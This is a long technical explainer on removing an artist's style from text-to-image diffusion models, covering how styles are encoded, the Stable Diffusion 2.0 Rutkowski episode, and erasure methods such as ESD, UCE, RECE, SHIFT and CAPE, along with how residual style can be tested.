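# Removing an Artist's Style from a Generative Image Model: Whether It Is Unlearning, and How to Test What Remains

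## What does an image model know about an artist's style, and what could be removed?

Text-to-image models turn a written description into a picture. Stable Diffusion, the best known of the openly available ones, appeared in August 2022. Its developers had trained it on captioned images from the web, including paintings and illustrations, and users quickly found that putting an artist's name in the prompt could produce something close to that artist's style. Several artists objected, and some sued. Researchers responded with methods of *style erasure*, which means any change to a trained model meant to stop it from producing one artist's style.

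Much of this work is called *machine unlearning*, the field that tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model. It is not obvious that the work belongs there, because a model can stop painting like Van Gogh when prompted to while keeping most of what it learned from his paintings. A few failed prompts aren't enough to tell whether that knowledge is gone. It therefore helps to know where a style could be stored in the model, and the easiest way to see this is to follow one prompt, "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh", through each step of image generation.

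### From noise to a harbour

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, the software mixes random noise into a picture and adjusts a neural network until the network estimates that noise well. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation this requires by first compressing the picture with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one shrinks images and the other restores them. According to Microsoft's catalogue page for Stable Diffusion 2, that model's autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each remaining position. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 block of 16,384 numbers, called the picture's latent, $z_0$.

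The noise goes in by a fixed recipe:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so that a low $t$ means a slightly grainy picture and a high $t$ means almost pure static. The network receives $z_t$, the step number and the caption in the form of vectors, $c$. Training minimises

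$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right],$$

the average squared gap between the noise that went in and the network's estimate of it, $\epsilon_\theta$. The $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers in which everything the network learns has to end up.

That formula has no term for artists. But suppose that pictures with "Van Gogh" in the caption tend to have thick, directional strokes and strong yellows against blue. Estimates that lean towards these features when the caption contains the name will then be better on average, so training pushes the weights that way, and this adjustment is all that learning the style involves.

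A separate text encoder splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes how the first version of Stable Diffusion used CLIP for this, a network that OpenAI had already trained to match images with their captions. Some of the model's information about the name "Van Gogh" therefore comes from CLIP's training data, a different collection of images from the one used to train the rest of the model.

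The embeddings reach the picture through cross-attention layers. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, slightly simplified, each layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c.$$

$\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's representation of the partly generated picture, $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the three $W$ matrices are weights. Every position in the picture supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and every token supplies a key and a value. The softmax converts the matches between a position's query and the keys into shares that add up to one, and the position receives the sum of the values weighted by those shares. Each token has its own shares, so they can be drawn as a map of where it acts, as *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) does for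 the words "bear" and "bird". In the example prompt, "harbour" should act mostly on the water and the quays. The artist's name doesn't refer to an object in the picture, so its influence presumably spreads over the whole canvas. In Stable Diffusion these layers work at four resolutions, from 64 positions a side down to 8, so the name could affect composition as well as brushwork.

Developers usually strengthen the prompt's pull with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed to blank out the conditioning information at random during training (a class label in their experiments, the caption in a text-to-image model), so that one network learns to estimate noise both with it and without it. At each step of generation the network then runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, $\varnothing$, and the software combines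 the two estimates:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With $s = 1$ this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. With a larger $s$, such as 7.5, the software multiplies the difference that the prompt makes, shown in brackets, by $s$. That difference points roughly in the direction that would make the picture easier to recognise as a match for the prompt, though Ho and Salimans note that a difference between two learned estimates need not correspond to any actual classifier.

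Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. The software computes the guided estimate, removes part of the noise, and repeats until the latent is clean. The autoencoder's decoder then turns that latent into pixels. The phrase "in the style of Van Gogh" affects the picture of the harbour only by changing $c$, which changes the bracketed term. If adding a name to the prompt doesn't change the estimate, guidance has no effect from that name to amplify.

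When the caption is blank, a Van Gogh painting still adjusts the network's weights, but without his name attached. Some of what the network learned from his paintings was therefore never tied to the words "Van Gogh."

### What "knowing the style" can mean

Someone who says an image model knows Van Gogh's style may mean that it links his name to a look, that it can render that look, or that his works influenced its weights. Some of these can be true of a model without the others, and most confusion about erasure comes from conflating them.

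The link between the artist's name and the look is the narrowest thing that could be removed. It runs from the text encoder through the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The link exists if typing the name moves the picture towards the look. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, describe the cross-attention weights as a "gateway to the prompt". They generated two similar images of a car, one with the word "car" in the prompt and one without. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the word was there, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other and don't take the text as input, contributed both times.

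When the network draws a car without being given the word, it is using the ability without the link. For Van Gogh, the ability is whatever in the weights can produce his strokes and colours from a suitable input, such as a description of the strokes, an embedding tuned for the purpose, or a lucky starting noise. This ability is probably not stored separately from other styles. When Gandikota and colleagues altered the layers outside cross-attention to erase Van Gogh's style, aspects of it also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. Altering only cross-attention removed his style when a prompt named him and left the other styles nearly untouched.

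Let $D$ be the training set and $A$ the artist's works within it. The influence of $A$ is the difference between the weights that training on $D$ produces and the weights that training on $D$ without $A$ would have produced. (Training involves chance, so strictly the comparison is between two distributions of weights.) This influence includes more than style, because Van Gogh's paintings also taught the network something about boats, cypresses and café chairs. It also excludes some of what the network learned about his style, since a network can pick that up from the many imitations on the web. Gandikota and colleagues make a related point when they distinguish their work from unlearning. They note that a style may come from "a large and unknown subset of the training data", while unlearning methods assume that somebody can list the items to remove.

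A model can also memorise a particular picture, which is easy to mistake for knowing a style. *The Starry Night* has a specific village, cypress and arrangement of swirls, and a model trained on enough copies may reproduce it nearly exactly. Researchers have extracted images from Stable Diffusion that closely match training examples. A style is more general. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) offer a working definition of style as the collection of global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective.

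Changing the subject of a prompt tests whether a model can separate an artist's style from what the artist usually painted. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for paintings in the style of 96 artists, first with no subject and then with a fixed one, such as a woman reading. The styles that came through without a subject mostly came through with one too, which copying paintings alone could hardly explain. But the separation isn't perfect. When the subject was a dog, which few of these artists painted, the styles of artists with varied subjects tended to hold up better than those of specialists (a correlation of 0.568). For a specialist like Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets, part of what people recognise as the style is the subject itself.

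Gandikota and colleagues tested five modern artists and artistic topics and saw no direct copies of specific works, though the model had plainly captured the styles. Deleting every memorised picture would do little for such artists.

### Suppression, removal and residual knowledge

"Unlearning" covers two different goals, which Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call targeted removal and targeted suppression. *Removal* eliminates the influence of the artist's works in the training data from the model's weights. *Suppression* makes the style less likely to appear in the outputs, whatever the weights still contain. Blocking the word "Gogh" with a filter is suppression, and so is editing the model to cut the link between the name and the style.

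By that standard, many of the field's terms overstate what its methods do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, define "concept forgetting" as the disentanglement of prompts from visual content, and they explicitly contrast it with unlearning. They reject simply deleting a name's embedding, which they say "doesn't forget anything in actuality", because a user can recover the concept by learning a new embedding. The same objection could apply to their own definition, since separating a prompt from visual content also leaves the content in the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) makes a finer distinction between guidance-based avoidance, which redirects the effect of the prompt but leaves the model able to render the style, and destruction-based removal, which makes the model unlikely to produce the style whatever the prompt. Even destruction-based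 removal concerns only what the model can produce, so a model could lose the ability to paint like Van Gogh while part of its skill at painting boats still came from his work.

Taking the works out of the data and training a new model is the one method of removal in the strict sense that needs no testing. Works that never entered training cannot have shaped the weights, so researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues deliberately keep the quotation marks because a trained model, unlike a dataset, has no rows for a developer to delete. They note that retraining avoids this problem only by going back to the stage when the data were still separate items.

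Retraining the whole model is also too expensive for a company to repeat for each artist who asks. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. Some procedures retrain only part of a model and give the same guarantee, if the developer has planned for them. Others adjust the finished weights and come with a proof that the result is, in some mathematical sense, close to a retrained model. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all of the methods that adjust finished weights with such a proof were for supervised models such as classifiers, and they do not carry over directly to generative ones.

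Retraining a model without certain images also guarantees little about its outputs. Bogen and colleagues argue that a model trained on no copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him, because generative models combine what they have learned. A real case points the same way. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The filter surely missed some explicit images, so the results don't show how many of those 417 images the model put together from innocent material.

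Zero is therefore the wrong target for a style too. *Residual knowledge* is what an erased model retains of the style beyond what a comparable model never trained on the artist's work would have. That comparison model is the *never-trained control*, and its score on any test of the style is the baseline to subtract. The baseline can be high because some artists' styles are so similar. The style detector that Somepalli and colleagues built regularly confused Claude Monet with Gustave Loiseau and Alfred Sisley, and Pablo Picasso with Georges Braque. A model trained on Sisley and Loiseau but never Monet would probably produce a passable Monet. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) tests whether generated images come closer to an artist's work than other human artists already do. Some human artists did trigger its test for copying,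 but in every case where the test flagged generated work, the human artist's work either passed or was flagged with lower confidence, which suggests that the flagged images went beyond the usual resemblance between artists.

### The name that stopped working

Greg Rutkowski paints fantasy scenes for games, and in 2022 his name was among the most popular additions to Stable Diffusion prompts. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) reports that he told Forbes the volume of imitations was "terrifying". Stability AI released version 2.0 that November, and users immediately complained that adding his name no longer had any useful effect.

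Many of them assumed that the company had thrown his pictures out. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, denied it, saying "There has been no specific filtering of artists here." In *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, written for Fortune, Meyer (2022) reported that Mostaque attributed the change to how the system encodes data. Meyer also thought it reasonable to assume that the company wanted to avoid legal action, which Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* gives the most specific account. The company had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a text encoder from the non-profit group LAION, and Mostaque said that "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not."

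Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* confirms the new encoder. It also lists a new set of training images, which the company chose for their aesthetic quality and then filtered to remove adult content. The company also trained the image network from scratch, so the episode is not a controlled test of changing the encoder alone. Mostaque's explanation is plausible and consistent, but it is the company's account of its own product.

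Somepalli and colleagues studied the models' outputs, using a detector that scores how close an image is to an artist's typical work. They suggest that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 is strong evidence that it is present. Version 1.4 captured Rutkowski's style, but version 2.1, which Stability AI had fine-tuned from 2.0 with a looser filter, did not. Citing a press report, they explained the difference by saying his works had been excluded from the training data. They guessed that the works of five other artists with low scores had also been excluded, or that their styles had been unlearned later. This contradicts Mostaque. The scores can't settle the disagreement, because a prompt with the artist's name tests whether the model links the name to the style, and that link would fail in the same way whether the pictures were missing from the training data or the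 encoder no longer associated anything with the name.

The image networks of both versions were trained on LAION's collection, and only version 1's text encoder was trained on OpenAI's. If Mostaque is right, this suggests that version 1 was trained on rather few pictures under Rutkowski's name, and that CLIP placed the name close to a whole genre of epic fantasy painting, which the network had learned from many artists' work. A fair part of the "Rutkowski" look would then have come from other artists, and removing his works would have left it largely intact. This is a guess, but nothing in the public record rules it out.

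In 2023 Futurism reported, following the news site Decrypt, that a LoRA let users produce Rutkowski-like pictures again. A LoRA is a small set of added weights trained on a few images to teach a model a style or subject. Because a LoRA is trained on new examples, its success doesn't show how much of Rutkowski's style the underlying model had kept.

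## How do the methods for erasing a style work?

If Mostaque's account is right, Stability AI broke the link between Greg Rutkowski's name and his style almost by accident when it replaced the text encoder. Style erasure breaks such links on purpose, and it starts from a finished model, which avoids the cost of training a new one.

Many of the methods that researchers published in 2023 and 2024 follow one recipe. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original network, with weights $\theta^*$, and adjusts a second copy, with weights $\theta$. Training brings the second copy's noise estimate for a prompt $c$ that names the artist as close as possible to a target that lacks the style:

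$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert^2\,\right]$$

*OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this formula to summarize the family of methods, which differ in the target and in which weights may change. The formula constrains the network's output only for the prompt $c$. Any change in its output for other inputs is a side effect of changing weights that several inputs share.

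### Steering the name away from the style

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, needs the artist's name and no pictures at all. Gandikota and colleagues wanted the edited model to make a picture $x$ less probable the better the description $c$, here "Van Gogh", fits it:

$$P_\theta(x) \;\propto\; \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ equals $P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns these ratios into differences, and a diffusion model's noise estimate is, up to a scaling factor, an estimate of exactly this kind of gradient. The result is a target for the noise estimate:

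$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes to the estimate, as in classifier-free guidance, but ESD subtracts a multiple of it instead of adding one. With $\eta = 1$, the default, the target is as far from the empty-prompt estimate as the old estimate was, but in the opposite direction. Van Gogh's name in the prompt now pushes a picture away from his style. Guidance multiplies this difference, so $s = 7.5$ makes the push 7.5 times stronger, provided that training has not changed the empty-prompt estimate.

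The derivation has a gap. It starts from $P_\theta(x)$, the probability of a picture regardless of the prompt, but training adjusts only the estimate for $c$. So a network could match the target perfectly and still paint swirling yellow skies as readily as before for some other input.

In each training step, the software uses the copy being trained to partly generate a picture from the artist's name. It then runs the frozen copy of the original model on this unfinished picture twice, once with the name and once without, and combines the two estimates into the target. The training therefore needs no other source of information about Van Gogh. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 steps, on one picture at a time.

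ESD has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the other layers of the denoising network. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, which a developer wants gone under every prompt. For artists they recommend ESD-x because it spares other artists' styles, although they describe its effect as specific to the prompt.

They make a much broader claim for ESD as a whole, saying that it permanently removes a concept from the model and that users cannot get around it even if they have the weights. In their user study of five modern artists and artistic topics, including Kelly McKernan and Thomas Kinkade, ESD-x erased the intended style better than two techniques that only steer the generation.

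### Giving the name another meaning

ESD steers the model away from a style without specifying what it should paint instead. Also in 2023, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. In this method, the developer replaces the erased concept with a broader one, called an anchor. For Grumpy Cat the anchor is "cat", and for Van Gogh it is "painting". When asked for a harbour in the style of Van Gogh, the edited model should paint the harbour it would have painted if the prompt had left out his name.

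Formally, the method reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the pictures that belong to the anchor prompt and the pictures that the edited model produces for the artist's prompt. For a diffusion model this again comes down to matching noise estimates, with the target

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c_{\text{anchor}}).$$

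Strictly speaking, the target should come from the frozen original model. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues take it from the copy being trained instead. They assume that the copy's behaviour on the anchor hardly changes, and they prevent training from adjusting the weights through the target.

One method for ablating a style starts with 200 prompts close in meaning to "painting", from which the model generates 1,000 pictures. Each prompt then gets "in the style of Van Gogh", or a variation on it, added to the end. The model is then given a noisy version of an ordinary painting and trained to respond to the prompt with the name as it would to the prompt without it. A second, simpler variant pairs the Van Gogh prompts with the ordinary paintings and trains the model on these false captions in the usual way. In tests on objects and characters, the first variant learned faster and did less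 damage to related concepts.

Both variants risk changing what the model produces for the anchor prompts. A prompt for a painting in the style of Van Gogh also contains the word "painting", so changing the model's output for that prompt could also change its output for "painting". Kumari and colleagues therefore keep training the model on the anchor prompts with their proper pictures at the same time.

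Kumari and colleagues tried changing three different sets of weights: the cross-attention key and value matrices, the text embedding of the concept, and the whole denoising network. When they changed only the embedding, a slight misspelling such as "Van Gough" still produced the style, which is consistent with what *Forget-Me-Not* said about deleting a name's embedding. They targeted Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí and Rutkowski, and report that after about five minutes of training per concept, the model produced pictures with similar content but without the artist's distinctive style. They define ablation as preventing the model from generating a concept "given its text condition", a more modest claim than the one for ESD.

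*Forget-Me-Not* trains the model to push the unwanted name's attention maps towards zero, and the other words in the prompt take up the attention that the name loses. The name's key then no longer matches the image's queries, whatever its value vector still contains.

### Rewriting the weights in one calculation

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that requires no training. It changes only the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. Each matrix's output is the matrix times its input, so the best edit is the solution to a least-squares problem, the same kind of problem as fitting a straight line to points.

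Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of the original matrices. The developer makes a list $E$ of names to erase, with embeddings $c_i$, and chooses a replacement $c_i^*$ for each, such as the embedding of "art". A second list, $P$, holds the names to preserve, with embeddings $c_j$. The new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2 .$$

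The first sum is small when "Kelly McKernan" produces the output that "art" used to produce. The second is small when the preserved names produce their old output. With $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$, the minimum has an explicit formula:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The edit computes this once for each key matrix and each value matrix. If a name has several tokens, the edit aligns its last token with the last token of the replacement.

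This approach can erase many artists at once. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the preserve list. They report that UCE can erase up to 100 artists before general quality suffers. With 100 erased, the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 31.32 to 30.08 on captions of everyday scenes. With 500 erased, it fell to 21.06 and the pictures deteriorated badly.

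The formula also makes it possible to see exactly what an edit leaves behind, and a toy version small enough to work by hand shows the main problem. Suppose that embeddings have only three entries. The first direction, $e_1 = (1,0,0)$, carries the name "Van Gogh". The second, $e_2 = (0,1,0)$, carries a description of thick, swirling strokes. The third, $e_3 = (0,0,1)$, carries the word "painting". The matrix turns each of them into two numbers, the amount of Van Gogh's look and the amount of plain painting:

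$$W^{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column is the output for one direction. The name and the description both give $(1,0)$, which is the full Van Gogh look, and "painting" gives $(0,1)$.

The developer now erases the name with "painting" as the replacement and preserves the other two directions. The sums in the second bracket of the formula add up to the identity matrix, so the inverse changes nothing and the three desired outputs become the columns of the new matrix:

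$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The name now gives $(0,1)$, a plain painting, while the description still gives $(1,0)$. Both sums in the objective are zero, so the edit is perfect by that measure.

Leaving "swirling strokes" off the preserve list doesn't erase the description. Users of UCE commonly add a small penalty on the total change to the matrix, $\lambda\lVert W - W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$, because without it the inverse may not exist. For a direction on neither list, only this penalty applies, and it is smallest when nothing changes. To erase the description, the developer would have to know about it and put it on the erase list. There is also a good reason to preserve it, because other artists paint with swirling strokes too.

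In a real model, directions overlap. For example, the embedding $0.6\,e_1 + 0.8\,e_2$ is partly name and partly description. The old matrix turns it into $(1.4, 0)$ and the new one into $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the edit weakens the style without removing it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also has sixteen cross-attention layers, each with a key and a value matrix, and its embeddings have 768 entries. This gives far more candidates for a second direction than the toy example does, but such a direction would have to work in all the layers at once to bring back the style fully.

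### Looking for the other route and closing it

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned this weakness into a method called RECE. After an edit with UCE, they look for an embedding $c'$ that has the same effect in the edited model as the erased name $c$ had in the original. Written out over all the key and value matrices $W_i$, they minimise

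$$\sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c' \rVert^2 ,$$

and this problem too has an explicit solution:

$$c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)\,c$$

In the toy example, the formula gives $c' = (0, \tfrac{1}{1+\lambda}, 0)$. For a small $\lambda$, this is almost exactly the second direction, the description of the strokes. Anyone who has both the old and new matrices can compute it. Gong and colleagues showed the same with nudity in Stable Diffusion. After a UCE edit, the word "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures, but the computed embedding produced nudes again.

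RECE then adds $c'$ to the erase list and edits the model again, and it can repeat the two steps. In the toy model, one more round would redirect the second direction to plain painting as well. No input to the matrix would then lead to Van Gogh, but users could no longer ask for swirling strokes either. Gong and colleagues found this problem in a full-size model, where erasing the computed embedding directly made pictures of unrelated things worse. They therefore include the term $\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$, which keeps the embedding short. They prove that erasing an embedding of length zero would change nothing, and infer that erasing a short one does little harm.

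Gong and colleagues ran RECE for three rounds to erase nudity and one to erase an artist's style. The whole edit took 3.4 seconds on a single graphics card, against 1.2 seconds for UCE alone and about an hour for ESD. It changes 2.23% of the denoising network's weights, the same ones as UCE. For Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan, they compared pictures from the edited and original models using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. They then subtracted the change in other artists' pictures from the change in the erased artist's. RECE had the largest difference of the five methods compared (0.23 for Van Gogh, against 0.20 for UCE and 0.14 for ESD-x), and Gong and colleagues call their erasure thorough and robust.

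STEREO, another method from 2024, searches more thoroughly for ways to bring a concept back before its final erasure. Its first stage alternates between erasing the concept and recovering it through textual inversion, which learns a new word vector from example images while the model's weights stay fixed. Each round finds another vector that recovers the concept, but each erasure damages the model a little more. The second stage therefore returns to the original model and erases the concept once, targeting all the learned vectors together, while using an anchor concept to protect what should stay.

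Both methods define a route as a text embedding, so they search only inputs that enter through the prompt and not other routes, such as a particular starting noise.

### Making the style itself unlikely

A more direct method is gradient ascent, which reverses the original training. It raises the loss on pictures in the artist's style instead of lowering it, so the network gets worse at denoising them and less likely to generate them.

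Kumari and colleagues tried this before they settled on anchors, and used it as a baseline:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\; \max\big(1 - L(x^*, c^*),\, 0\big) + \lambda\lVert \hat\theta - \theta\rVert^2$$

Here $x^*$ stands for pictures of the unwanted concept and $c^*$ for their prompts. The first term rewards a higher loss only until the loss reaches 1, and the second keeps the weights near their old values. Without this cap the training would never finish, since a noise estimate can always get worse.

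With longer training, the baseline model gradually produced noise, and related concepts degraded more than under Concept Ablation. For instance, when Kumari and colleagues erased the robot R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, the baseline changed pictures of BB-8, another robot from the films, more than their own method did. But they compared the methods on characters and objects rather than styles, and in both methods they changed only the cross-attention layers. The unwanted pictures also kept their usual prompts. This form of gradient ascent acts mainly on the link to the name, so the results are weak evidence about how gradient ascent on all the weights would affect the ability to render a style.

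Task vectors reach for the same goal by subtraction. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures in the artist's style, so that it paints in that style more strongly than before. The difference between the new weights and the old ones is the task vector, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the original:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{style}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{erased}} = \theta - \alpha\,\tau$$

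Ilharco and colleagues introduced this kind of arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). It assumes that changes to a model's weights roughly add, so if adding a change strengthens a skill, subtracting it weakens that skill. The LoRA that let users make Rutkowski-style pictures again is a change that strengthens a skill, and subtracting its weights, scaled by a suitable factor, would be a task-vector erasure.

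The subtraction uses no prompt and changes every weight that the fine-tuning moved, in any layer. It can therefore affect the model's ability to produce the style as well as the link from prompt to style. This makes the factor $\alpha$ hard to choose. Fine-tuning on Van Gogh also teaches a model about oil paint, cypresses and the colour yellow, and subtracting too much removes that knowledge along with the style.

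*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes destruction-based removal from guidance-based avoidance. Gradient ascent and task vectors are closest to removal, while ESD-x, Concept Ablation on the cross-attention layers, and UCE are closest to avoidance. The distinction isn't sharp, because ESD-u trains on a prompt but changes weights that also operate without one.

### Leaving the weights as they are

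A style can also be suppressed during generation, without changing the weights. The oldest method of this kind, the negative prompt, puts the artist's name where guidance normally uses an empty prompt. If that name is "Van Gogh", the software amplifies the difference between the model's predictions for the user's prompt and for "Van Gogh", which moves the picture away from his style. ESD in effect trains a similar push into the weights. Gandikota and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both want it there because anyone who has the code and the weights can delete the line of code that does the steering.

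That objection matters less for a company that runs the model on its own servers, and newer models have made steering more attractive. FLUX.1, released by Black Forest Labs in 2024, is a flow transformer, which learns to predict the direction from noise to picture rather than the noise itself. It has 12 billion weights, compared with under one billion in the denoising network of the early Stable Diffusion versions. It also has no separate cross-attention layers. Its "double-stream" blocks process the text and the picture in two tracks that attend to each other, so UCE and ESD-x need adapting. ESD is even harder to apply to the fast version, FLUX.1 [schnell], because ESD relies on guidance to make its target and this version runs at a fixed guidance setting.

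Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) leave FLUX's weights unchanged in *SHIFT*. For each style, they write 20 pairs of prompts that differ only in a phrase such as "Van Gogh style" and record the text-stream activations after each of the 19 double-stream blocks. The average difference within pairs gives a direction for each block and token. During generation, the software subtracts a multiple of that direction from the activations. Directions computed at the first denoising step work about as well as separate ones for every step, because the text has most of its influence early in generation.

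SHIFT varies the strength of the subtraction with the prompt, because applying it to every picture would do needless harm. It compares the prompt's embedding with that of the style's name. It subtracts nothing if the similarity is below 0.2, and above that the strength rises with the similarity, up to a limit. A simple classifier adjusts the strength further by estimating from the text track whether the style is present. SHIFT therefore acts when a prompt is recognisably about Van Gogh, but not when a picture comes to look like his work for some other reason.

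Konovalova and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o whether the pictures were in the artist's style. On FLUX.1 [schnell], the share of yes answers for Van Gogh fell from 80% to 20% with SHIFT and to 23% with UCE. The share for McKernan fell from 88% to 30% with SHIFT, but only to 62% with UCE. Some of the older methods had no recommended settings for FLUX, so the gap between them and SHIFT may partly reflect how well they were adapted. According to the paper, SHIFT "does not remove the concept from the model weights", and its developers offer it as a complement to methods that change the weights.

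### Pictures built from tokens

Another group of recent image models, called autoregressive models, works more like a language model. They represent a picture as a long sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of visual elements, and generate it by predicting one token after another. They don't estimate noise, so ESD's target can't be applied to them in its original form.

Shakibania and colleagues carried the idea over by applying the same subtraction to the model's scores for the next token. Let $x_{<k}$ be the visual tokens so far and $\ell$ the scores for every possible next token. Their method, Obliviate, sets the target

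$$\ell_{\text{target}} = \ell_{\theta^*}(x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\ell_{\theta^*}(x_{<k}, c) - \ell_{\theta^*}(x_{<k}, \varnothing)\big].$$

The method works only if $x_{<k}$ is the same sequence in all three places. An earlier method, EAR, compared the scores along two pictures generated separately, one with the prompt and one without. After a few hundred tokens, two such pictures have little in common, so the bracket measures the difference between unrelated images rather than the effect of the prompt. In tests by Shakibania and colleagues, the model's general ability collapsed before the unwanted concept was gone. Obliviate generates one picture with the unwanted prompt and computes both sets of scores along it. It also trains on every position in the sequence at once and matches the whole distribution over next tokens, since many tokens can continue a picture equally well.

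They report large reductions in nudity, gore and brand logos on Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro. On one set of prompts designed to defeat erasure, the nudity score for Liquid fell from 91.58 to 3.15. None of these targets is an artist's style. A logo occupies a few tokens, while a style may affect nearly all of them, so it is unclear whether the method works as well for a painter's style.

### Separating style from content

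Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, argue that erasure methods designed for objects are poorly suited to styles. They replaced the original model's sixteen cross-attention layers with their edited versions, one at a time, to measure how much each contributed to the erasure. The three most important layers accounted for 84% of the effect for celebrities, 54% for objects and 48% for artists' styles.

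Styles were the most spread out of the three, but only slightly more than objects, while celebrities were far less spread out than either. The experiment shows where an edit takes effect, but it can't show where the style itself is located, because it covers only the cross-attention layers. It still gives some support to the guess that there is no single place in the network where a developer could remove a style.

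Their answer, CAPE (an earlier version went by the name DICE), works at generation time and tries to subtract the style while leaving the content. Say a user asks for a harbour in the style of Van Gogh. The software adds two more prompts, one for a different subject in the same style, such as a wheat field by Van Gogh, and one for the same subject in a different style, such as a harbour by Rembrandt. It records the network's internal features for all three. The harbour by Van Gogh is the anchor $A$, the wheat field the positive example $P$ and the harbour by Rembrandt the negative example $N$. CAPE then looks for directions $u$ in the features that maximise

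$$\frac{\lVert \Sigma_{PA}\,u \rVert^2}{u^{\top}\Sigma_{AA}\,u \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \Sigma_{NA}\,u \rVert^2}.$$

Each $\Sigma$ is a table of covariances, which measure how strongly features in two pictures vary together. The numerator is large for directions that the two Van Goghs share, and the denominator is large for directions that the two harbours share, which lowers the ratio. A standard calculation, the generalised eigenvalue problem, ranks the directions by this ratio, and Zhang and colleagues keep the top 15.

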